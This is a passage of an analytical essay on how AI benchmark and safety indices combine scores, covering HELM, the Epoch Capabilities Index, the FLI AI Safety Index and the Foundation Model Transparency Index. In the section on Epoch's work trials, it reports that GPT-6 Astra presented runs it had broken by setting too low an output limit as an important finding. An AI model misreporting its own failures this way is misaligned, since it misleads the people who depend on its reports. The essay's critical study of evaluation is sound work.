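Adding scores assumes that the numbers measure something real and are comparable from one voter to another. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) sets out both assumptions for voters and benchmarks. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds for numerical scores that aren't comparable, that is, when each voter's scale can be stretched or shifted separately without changing what it means. Comparing models' totals requires a point on one scenario to be worth a fixed number of points on every other. The zeros need not match, because adding ten to every model's score on one scenario raises all the totals equally.

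Mean win rate instead assumes that if six models score between A and B on one scenario and none do on another, the gap between A and B is probably more important on the first. The other models therefore provide a rough measure of distance without a common unit. This works best with a large and varied set of models, and badly when one developer has entered several near-copies, because these can make a small gap look large.

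### Diversity against stability

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) studied how much this matters in practice, using seven cardinal benchmarks, which combine scores, and eleven ordinal ones, which combine rankings. Because exact values are hard to compute, they approximated each benchmark's diversity, which is how much the ranking of the models differs between tasks, and its sensitivity, which is how much irrelevant changes to the tasks affect it. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), which describes the accompanying software, gives two examples of irrelevant changes: adding weak models, and changing a metric in ways that should not matter.

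Zhang and Hardt found that the more diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive to irrelevant changes, which could greatly alter the rankings on existing benchmarks. The *BenchBench* description extends this trade-off between diversity and stability to all multi-task benchmarks, but a study of eighteen benchmarks can't establish that.

Adding models to a comparison can change which of two models, A and B, has the higher mean win rate. Suppose A beats B on $a$ scenarios and B beats A on $b$. With only these two models, A has $a-b$ more wins, and each added model can reduce that lead by at most $b$. If there are five scenarios and A wins them all, no number of added models can put B ahead. If A wins four and B wins one, it takes at least four added models, but if A wins three and B wins two, one can be enough. Similarly, changing the units of the scores can change which model has the higher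 average, unless one model scores at least as well as the other on every scenario.

This is awkward for HELM, which was meant to cover many different abilities. A benchmark whose tasks all produced the same ranking would be perfectly stable, but any one task would then be enough to produce that ranking.

Later work has found that model rankings differ even within a single benchmark. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini report that they vary substantially between MMLU's subjects, although all of them use multiple-choice questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* extends the voting analogy to cheating by comparing a developer who trains a model on a benchmark's own data to someone who manipulates an election. The effort needed to manipulate the result can differ for each dataset.

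Gordienko and colleagues looked for cases in which the conflict disappears. They dropped universal domain, since real metrics do not produce every possible combination of rankings. One pattern that helps is single-peakedness, which means the models can be placed in a line so that each metric has one best model and the others get worse the farther they are from it on either side. On MMLU's questions about human ageing, for example, the line runs from the newer GPT-4 to the older GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. The newer GPT-4 was the most accurate, the older one did best on length, and GPT-3.5 was the fastest. With an odd number of metrics, single-peakedness guarantees that pairwise majority gives a consistent ranking and satisfies Arrow's other conditions. Here the older GPT-4 beats each of the others on two of the three metrics.

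The researchers tested 83 sets of models with various combinations of six metrics. Pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 94 per cent of cases, against 67 per cent for random rankings. The high figure is less reassuring because four of the six metrics are slightly different ways of checking whether an answer is right, and at least 60 of the sets contain only three to five models. With two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric, the ranking was consistent 99.9 per cent of the time, presumably because the two accuracy metrics nearly always agreed and outvoted the third, which comes close to letting accuracy alone decide the ranking. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, the figure was 81 per cent.

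When there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend naming the model that beats every other, if there is one. Otherwise they suggest a shortlist, the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it. A buyer can then choose from the shortlist by the metric that matters most. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, they got a consistent ranking for 40 of 80 datasets, a single winner for another 21 and a shortlist for 18 of the remaining 19.

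### The return to mean scores

Liang and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2023 that a mean win rate depends on which models are compared. In March 2025, Stanford CRFM (2025), the centre behind HELM, abandoned it for a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, which ranked 22 models by their mean score on five scenarios. The centre cited this dependence and also said that small changes in scores can swap ranks and so affect mean win rate too much.

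The table of A, B and C also illustrates the second reason. If A's score in scenario 4 rises from 60 to 63, its average score rises by only 0.6 points, but its mean win rate rises from 60 to 80 per cent and B's falls from 70 to 60.

To average scores, the team again had to choose a common scale. Four of the five scenarios give a percentage, but in WildBench, a test of dialogue, AI judges rate answers from 1 to 10. The team converted a rating of 1 to 0% and a rating of 10 to 100%, so one rating point counts as much as about 11 percentage points of accuracy in the other scenarios.

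The size of a lead now also matters. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674, mainly because of its high score on a set of very hard mathematics problems. Other models led on the remaining four scenarios.

The centre kept the mean score for HELM Long Context in September 2025 and HELM Arabic in December. HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* ruled out new evaluations from 1 June 2026, so there will be no more official leaderboards on which to change the method.

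HELM Long Context, which tests how well models handle very long texts, shows how much the choice of rule can matter. These are its top five models out of eleven, with mean win rates calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Mean score | *Mean win rate (not HELM's)* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | *92%* |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | *64%* |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | *68%* |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | *64%* |
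| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | *70%* |

Llama 4 Maverick ranks fifth by mean score but second by mean win rate. It beats GPT-4.1 mini at summarising novels by 0.161 to 0.160, which counts as a full win. GPT-4.1 mini has a much larger lead on HotPotQA, a question-answering task, where it scores 0.64 to Maverick's 0.55, but this also counts as only one win.

The mean score, by contrast, barely depends on summarisation. Scores on that task range only from 0.110 to 0.176, so going from worst to best adds 0.013 to a model's mean, compared with 0.070 on HotPotQA.

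## The Epoch Capabilities Index: weights estimated from data

HELM could average its scores because every model on a leaderboard was run on the same tests. The research group Epoch AI wanted to compare models released years apart, which often have few tests in common. Old benchmarks are too easy for new models, and old models would score almost zero on new benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a single number for each model from whatever scores exist.

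*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the index. Its table had 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but only 1,324 of the 6,802 cells contained a score. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the paper and two DeepMind researchers helped write it, though Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent product.

### One curve for each benchmark

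Ho and colleagues assume that each AI model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and that each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. It is steep when the tasks are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then lets a model solve most of them. The formula resembles the one in item response theory, but it applies to a model's score on a whole benchmark instead of its answers to single questions.

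Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 0.2, and the easier one has a difficulty of 130. Model X was tested only on the easier benchmark, Z only on the harder one, and Y on both. The percentages in italics are predicted scores for the benchmarks a model was not tested on.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | *12%* | 130 |
| Y | 88% | 50% | 140 |
| Z | *94%* | 69% | 144 |

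X's score of 50 per cent puts it at 130. Y is ten points higher, at 140, because $1/(1+e^{-0.2\times10})$ is 0.88. Y scores 50 per cent on the hard benchmark, so its difficulty must also be 140, and Z's score of 69 per cent on it puts Z at 144. Z is therefore 14 points ahead of X, although they have no test in common.

Everything in this example depends on Y. If Y were unusually good at the hard benchmark, that benchmark would look easier than it is and the estimate of Z's capability would be too low. Real scores never fit the curves exactly, so Ho and colleagues used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared errors, with a small penalty for extreme values. They also left out models with three or fewer scores.

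The cells are not empty at random. A developer may publish only a model's best results, which would make the model look more capable than it is. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running some benchmarks itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards.

Developers may also train their models for well-known tests. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing benchmarks on which at least one big developer had reported a score with benchmarks on which none had. The models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about eleven weeks of progress at the usual rate. The difference could easily be due to chance.

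### Fixing the scale

Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because only the differences between capability and difficulty matter. Multiplying them all by ten and dividing the slopes by ten also leaves the predictions unchanged. Someone therefore has to choose a zero point and a unit, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI stretched and shifted the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80.

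Epoch AI says that a ten-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, which would make it an interval scale. But this depends on the shape of the curve relating capability to benchmark scores. On a logistic curve, going from 95 to 99 per cent takes as much extra capability as going from 50 to 84. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent, on which going from 95 to 99 takes as much as going from 50 to 54. The two versions fit the data almost equally well, accounting for 86.4 and 86.8 per cent of the variation in scores, so the data give little reason to prefer one spacing to the other.

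Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, because each one measures something related to capability but not identical to it. If so, the index can still show that one model is more capable than another, but not whether the latest improvement was bigger than the one before.

### Weights that change from model to model

Nobody at Epoch AI decides that a coding benchmark counts for 15 per cent, as the editors of the Artificial Analysis index do. The benchmarks still don't count equally. How much a score affects a model's capability depends on how steep the benchmark's curve is at that score. For a model with an expected score of $p_b$ on benchmark $b$, the steepness is

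$$g_b = \alpha_b\,p_b(1-p_b).$$

If the curves stay fixed and the model's scores lie close to them, raising its score on benchmark $b$ by a small amount $\Delta$ raises its estimated capability by about

$$\frac{g_b}{g_1^2+g_2^2+\dots+g_n^2}\,\Delta,$$

where the sum covers the benchmarks the model has taken. The fraction in front of $\Delta$ plays the part of a weight. For a given slope, it is largest when the model scores 50 per cent and almost nothing when the model scores close to 0 or 100.

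Suppose that model Z also takes the easy benchmark and scores 94 per cent, as predicted. A percentage point on the hard benchmark then affects Z's estimated capability about four times as much as one on the easy benchmark. If model X takes both, the easy benchmark counts more than twice as much as the hard one. Epoch AI says that harder benchmarks are more informative about general capability, which is true for the best models. But a benchmark on which a model gets almost nothing right shows little more than that the model's capability is well below the benchmark's difficulty.

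An advantage of estimating weights from data, rather than fixing them, is that a benchmark stops affecting the comparison between the leading models once they all approach 100 per cent on it, so no editor has to remove it. As in a weighted sum, though, a high score on one benchmark can still offset a low score on another.

Epoch AI's choice of benchmarks also affects the weights. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight, even with the same questions and answers. This is the double counting that the OECD handbook warned about.

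Ho and colleagues tested how much the choice of benchmarks mattered by dropping some at random and refitting the model, repeating this a hundred times. The estimated rate of progress barely changed, with a median of 0.54 units a year against 0.55 for the full set. This is reassuring about the long-run trend, but less so about the order of two leading models a point apart, which a handful of benchmarks could decide.

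### Evidence for one strong factor

The method works only if a single number can predict most of a model's scores. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. Pairs from the same subject and pairs from different subjects had similar medians. One was 0.68 and the other 0.79, but Epoch's page is inconsistent about which is which. Each benchmark's correlation with the index ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90, though these correlations are high partly because the index includes the benchmarks.

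Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The first such sum accounted for about half of that variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model that does well on one of these tests tends to do well on the rest. The twelve largest weights ran from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, down to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

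The logistic curves accounted for much more than half, 86 per cent, but that figure also reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks. Nearly every model does better on easy benchmarks than on hard ones, and that pattern is unrelated to how similarly the benchmarks rank the models. The figure of half may itself be slightly too high, because many cells were empty in this analysis as well and Epoch filled them with scores from the five most similar models, which probably made the data look more orderly than they are.

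The range of models matters even more. Epoch AI notes that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Suppose that each benchmark score is the sum of general capability, with variance $V$, and a skill specific to that benchmark, with variance $S$. The correlation between two benchmarks is then

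$$r = \frac{V}{V+S}.$$

If $V$ is four times $S$, the correlation is 0.8. Among the leading models, general capability varies much less. If its standard deviation is a quarter as large, $V$ is a sixteenth as large and the correlation drops to 0.2. An index can therefore rank a long list of models very well and still be a poor guide to which of the top two will do better on a particular task.

Ho and colleagues also tested the index against an external measure, the time horizon published by the research group METR. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. The index's capability score accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the median for single benchmarks was 62 per cent. The comparison partly provides an outcome to predict, which Dawes had and the Artificial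 Analysis index lacks. But METR's tasks were all in software. Newer models also do better on both measures, so a good part of the match could come from the models' release dates.

### Claudiness

After removing the first component, Epoch looked at what was left. The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce, and the rest looked like noise. It gave these weights to the benchmarks that mattered most:

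| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer's graphical interface | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Understanding physics from pictures | −0.28 |
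| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |

The writer first described this component as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics. A colleague looked at the table and said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the nickname "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

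The second component, Claudiness, is by construction uncorrelated with the first, general capability. Two models with the same index score can be at opposite ends of the Claudiness scale. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an index score into an expected score on each benchmark, but these curves would give both models the same expected scores.

Epoch offers two explanations for why one factor dominates. In what it calls the deep world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. Scores on existing benchmarks would look much the same in either world.

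The difference matters for a task that no benchmark covers. In the deep world, a high score is good evidence that the model will manage the task, but in the contingent world it is good evidence only if the developer also trained the model for something similar. Claudiness slightly favours the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, though Epoch thinks this evidence is weak. A better test would be to try the models on an unusual task and see whether the results follow the general factor, but outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for them.

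Epoch also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that the general index put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164. A programmer using the general index would therefore have picked the model that scored lower in software engineering.

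The two-point lead was not very stable either. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, level with Gemini 4 Argon and just behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which shared first place. Fable may have had new results by then, but its score could have changed without any. Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together, so results for other models can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, which in turn changes the estimated capability of every model tested on it.

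### Two models that tie on the index but not at work

In October 2026 Epoch tried six models on eleven tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Staff marked the results against a list of requirements for each task. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were also close on the index, tied for first with 65 per cent each.

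Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported results for six models in November, again graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on the index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

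Hand grading can catch failures that an automatic check would probably miss. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily. However, the marks partly reflect one organisation's preferences, and another employer might have liked the chart.

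The average also makes the models look closer to replacing people than they are, because it lets strengths offset weaknesses. An employer who needs finished work applies something more like a pass-fail test. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. They also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Dropping tasks once a model can do them keeps the test difficult, but also guarantees that the remaining tasks show models falling short.

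The November gap shows that models with equal index scores can perform differently on a particular set of tasks, but not how well the index predicts work in general. With six models, a correlation of 0.8 between index scores and work scores would have a usual 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 0.98. The gap itself is also uncertain. If the difference between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, an average difference of 17 points over eleven tasks would have a margin of error of about 17 points.

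Other tests of real work give differing results. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra came first in the ranking by Kan and colleagues. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of freelance projects on which human judges rated an AI's work at least as good as a professional's. The share was 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. In June, ProPakistani reported index scores of 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. This may be another case of models with nearly equal index scores performing very differently at work, but the freelance projects tested the plain GPT-5.5, which may have a lower index score than the Pro version.

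### Safety scores that repeat capability

A general factor can also affect a column that is supposed to measure something else. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared the results of AI safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher safety scores as progress in safety, the practice the title refers to.

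Suppose a scorecard has one column for capability and one for safety, with equal weights and equal spread. If the two have a correlation of $r$, the correlation between the total and capability alone is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}.$$

When $r$ is zero, this is 0.71, so the safety column makes a real difference to the ranking. When $r$ is 0.9, it is 0.97. Safety still has half the nominal weight, but the ranking is almost the same as it would be without the safety column.

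One remedy is to compare each model's safety score with the score that its capability predicts. If $r=0.9$ and both scores are measured in standard deviations from the average, a model with a capability of 1 has a predicted safety score of 0.9, so an actual score of 0.7 is below prediction. A weaker model with a capability of −1 has a predicted score of −0.9, so an actual score of −0.5 is above prediction. The weaker model does better for its capability, even though its safety score is lower. This adjustment leaves only 19 per cent of the variation in safety scores, and some of that will be measurement error.

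Readers need the adjusted score to judge whether a developer's safety research achieved anything. The original score is the right one for choosing a model to answer medical questions, because a false answer does the same harm whatever its cause. A high correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark fails to measure safety, since more capable models may in fact make fewer dangerous mistakes.

Ren and colleagues propose to define AI safety research by goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". This would keep researchers from taking credit for progress that would have happened anyway. But it would be too narrow as a definition of safety itself, because it would exclude any danger that better general capability reduces.

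The correlations from 2024 may also overstate how closely safety scores track capability among today's leading models. They cover dozens of models of different sizes, which vary more in general capability than the leading models do, and the formula for $r$ above shows how quickly a correlation can fall when that variation shrinks. Capability and safety scores can diverge, as with GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a high total on the Artificial Analysis index but also a high hallucination rate.

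## The AI Safety Index: experts' grades for companies

The AI Safety Index grades the practices of AI companies, not their models. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes it about twice a year. Its marks are experts' judgments, so they are closer to the scores of Richardson and de Piles than to those of the benchmark indices.

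The newest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains. An indicator is a topic on which the institute collects facts, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. A domain is what earlier sections called a criterion. The institute's staff gathered evidence from company documents, research papers, news reports and test results until 3 June 2026, and sent each company a 35-question survey. A panel of seven experts, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, then graded the companies.

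These are the full grades of three companies, with the number of indicators in brackets:

| Domain | What it covers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | Tests for dangerous abilities, by the company and by outsiders | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms (9) | Safety test results, privacy, incidents, military use | B− | C | D− |
| Safety frameworks (4) | Published rules for identifying and handling severe risks | B− | C+ | C− |
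| Existential safety (4) | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people | D+ | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability (4) | Legal structure and protection of whistleblowers | B | C | D+ |
| Information sharing (10) | Openness about models and risks, and positions on regulation | B+ | B− | D+ |
| *Overall* | | *C+ (2.66)* | *C (2.28)* | *D+ (1.32)* |

Google DeepMind came third with a C. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

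Four of the nine indicators for current harms come from safety tests of models, but the reviewers consider them together with other factors, such as how a company responded to incidents. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use. A buyer could use the scores to choose which suppliers to question, but would still have to test the product.

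### From letters to numbers and back

Reviewers give each company one letter grade per domain and decide for themselves how much each indicator in a domain counts. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the scale American schools use, from 4.3 for A+ and 4.0 for A down to 0.7 for D− and 0 for F. It averages the reviewers' numbers for each domain and then averages the six domains with equal weights.

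The institute apparently converts an average back into a letter by treating each letter's number as the lowest score that earns it. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B− (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but it gets a C+. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C when its score fell by 0.03, from 2.31 in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), to 2.28 in this one. The new report gives the 2.28 as a C in its table but as a C+ in its text.

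As with Richardson's marks, equal steps in the numbers may not mean equal steps in quality. On the institute's scale, going from F to D− adds 0.7, while going from D− to D adds only 0.3. A reviewer's choice between F and D− therefore affects the average more than twice as much as a choice between D− and D. Schools may have good reasons to treat a bare pass this way, but a company's first modest safety measure doesn't obviously deserve more credit than its second.

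### A failed domain under a passing grade

Suppose that a company gets a B, worth 3.0, in five domains and zero in existential safety. Its overall score is

$$\frac{5\times3.0+0}{6}=2.5,$$

which is a C+, the highest overall grade that any company got. Under a geometric mean the same company would get zero.

In the actual results, six of the nine companies got an F for existential safety, and three of them, Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, still passed overall. Anthropic would keep its overall C+ even with a zero for existential safety. Its D+ in that domain is worth at least 1.3 and less than 1.7, so a zero would lower its overall score by less than 0.3, to about 2.4.

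The institute partly guards against this by printing all six domain grades directly below the overall grade, including in its two-page summary. It also lists companies' weakness in existential safety among its main findings. But news reports tend to lead with the overall grades, and a reader who sees only a C+ can't tell that one of the domain grades behind it is a D+ or an F.

Someone who thinks losing control of advanced AI would be a catastrophe may object to any rule that lets openness about system prompts make up for having no plan to prevent it. Using each company's lowest grade as its overall grade would fix this. Anthropic and OpenAI would then get D+, Google DeepMind D, and everyone else F. But Meta, which has a published safety framework, would get the same grade as Mistral, which has none. The institute wants to pressure companies to improve, so it has some reason to prefer a rule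 that rewards partial progress.

Averaging can hide a failure within a domain too. The reviewers criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the company's system had been used. Anthropic still has the highest grade for current harms, partly because of good results on safety tests. Because the reviewers grade whole domains, nobody can see how much they took off for the military work.

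Readers can apply their own weights to the printed domain grades, but this hardly changes the order of the top four companies. Anthropic's letter grades are at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's are at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's are higher than Meta's in all six. OpenAI's unrounded score for risk assessment is slightly higher than Anthropic's, so OpenAI could come first only if a reader gave that domain most of the weight.

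Lower in the ranking, the letter grades can be misleading. Alibaba Cloud has the same grades as Z.ai in five domains and a better one in governance, D− against F. Yet Z.ai ranks higher, with an overall score of 0.88 against 0.87. Each letter covers a range of scores, so Z.ai must have scored higher in some of the domains where the two have the same letter. The institute could prevent this confusion by printing the domain scores as numbers.

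### How much the reviewers disagreed

The institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes no measure of their spread, but the scores show that the reviewers were not unanimous. Z.ai's overall score of 0.88 means that its six domain scores add up to about 5.3. Its three passing grades, C−, D− and D, correspond to scores below 2.0, 1.0 and 1.3, which total less than 4.3. The remaining point or so must come from the three domains in which Z.ai got an F. A domain scores zero if every reviewer gives it an F, and an F domain must score below 0.7, so at least two of the three must have received a passing grade from at least one reviewer.

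The written comments explain some of the disagreement. On governance, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others pointed out that there were also no reports of whistleblowers or of retaliation against them. Reviewers who agree on every fact can still give different grades, depending on whether they see an empty record as a failure or as a lack of evidence.

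Without the spread of the reviewers' grades, readers can't tell which gaps between companies are meaningful. Suppose four reviewers grade each domain and their grades have a standard deviation of 0.7, about the distance from a C to a B−. The standard error is then 0.35 for a domain's average and about 0.14 for the overall score. If the errors were independent, the gap between two companies would have a margin of error of about 0.4, slightly more than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. The real margin is probably smaller, because a strict reviewer is likely to be strict with both companies, which leaves the gap unchanged. Even so, the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to be meaningful.

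Strictness is a bigger problem for comparisons between domains. The institute assigned reviewers by expertise, so not every reviewer graded every domain. Existential safety has the lowest grades of the six domains. The companies may well be worst at it, as the comments suggest, but some of the difference could come from stricter reviewers. Publishing anonymous grades for each domain would help separate the two explanations.

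### Companies that do not answer

Of the nine companies graded, the five that answered the 2026 survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) all ranked above the four that did not (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral).

The institute describes no fixed penalty for companies that do not answer its survey, but not answering can lower a company's grades in two ways. Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Reviewers also grade companies that do not answer on the basis of public information, so a company gets no credit for a good policy it has not published. The institute admits that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Many of the questions concern whistleblowing, where companies often keep their policies internal.

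The first effect is small, but it can change a company's grade. Suppose the reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally and gave xAI zero for not answering. Full marks on that indicator would have raised its score for information sharing by 0.4 and its overall score from 0.65 to 0.72, changing its grade from F to D−.

xAI had answered the previous survey, and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65 between the two editions. Its largest falls were in information sharing, from C to D, and in governance, from D to F, the domains where a missing survey should matter most. This fits the idea that silence cost it marks, though the institute also found little evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team. The ranking as a whole is weaker evidence, because companies with good practices to report have more reason to answer.

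Answering has its own weakness. The institute cannot check what companies tell it and has to assume that their official statements are true.

### Comparing one edition with another

Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* gives the scores from the first edition, published in 2024. Six companies have scores from then and from the two latest editions:

| Company | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
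|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.65 |

Anthropic's score rose by 0.54 points between 2024 and winter 2025, mostly because its grade in one domain went from D+ to A−. That domain was called "Transparency & Communication" in 2024 and "Information Sharing" by 2025. Its contents also changed. For example, one current indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement on superintelligence from October 2025. The two grades therefore do not measure quite the same thing, although Anthropic may have become much more open in that year.

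The institute changed the index less between the last two editions than between earlier ones. It added two indicators under current harms, one on major incidents and one on military use. Meta's grade in that domain fell from D+ to D−, and the reviewers mentioned a $375 million jury finding over children's safety, which the new incident indicator would cover. Trager also joined the panel. If a domain has five reviewers and a newcomer grades every company one full letter higher than the person he replaces, every company's score in that domain rises by 0.2. A rise of that size in every domain would exceed the overall change since winter for each of the top three companies.

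Anthropic's total barely changed between the last two editions, although its grades rose in four domains (current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety and governance) and fell in the other two (risk assessment and information sharing).

A company's rank can change for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. Alibaba Cloud rose from eighth to sixth even though its score fell from 0.98 to 0.87, because xAI's and DeepSeek's scores fell further.

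### A hundred yes-or-no questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team led from Stanford has published since 2023, leaves much less to judgment. It measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) breaks transparency into 100 indicators meant to be "concrete, specific, and decidable". One indicator is whether the developer discloses the size of its model. A company gets a point for each indicator it meets, so its score is a count out of 100.

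In that first edition, ten companies averaged 37 and the best scored 54, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Each of 82 indicators was satisfied by at least one company. A developer could therefore have scored 82 by disclosing only the kinds of information that at least one company had already disclosed.

The latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. Their average score was 40, according to aicatnews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Aigazine gives IBM's score as 95, Mistral's as 18 and Midjourney's as 14. The average was lower than in the previous edition, but companies had not necessarily become more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team had changed some indicators and made several harder to satisfy.

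Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that participation also fell, from 14 companies submitting reports on their own transparency for the 2024 edition to seven for 2025. The team wrote the reports for the other six companies, including Mistral and Midjourney. A company that writes its own report can earn points by disclosing new information, whereas the team can only find what is already public. Refusing to take part differs from withdrawing information that used to be public, though it is arguably a kind of secrecy.

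Yes-or-no questions let other people repeat the scoring. If two people disagree about a company's total, they can find the indicator on which they differ and look at the evidence. In 2023 the team sent companies their scores to contest before publication, and published the score and justification for each indicator. In the AI Safety Index, by contrast, a company that objects to its D+ for risk assessment can dispute the evidence or the comments, but it does not know which reviewer gave which grade or how much any indicator counted.

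Because every indicator has the same weight, disclosing the size of a model earns as much as disclosing a serious risk. If one company answers 30 questions about how it built and distributes its model and none about risks, while another answers only the 20 questions about risks and safeguards, the first scores 30 and the second 20, even if the second has told the public far more of what it needs to know. A company that wants a higher score also has an incentive to start with the least burdensome disclosures. As in any equally weighted list, a subject counts for more if the team divides it into more questions.

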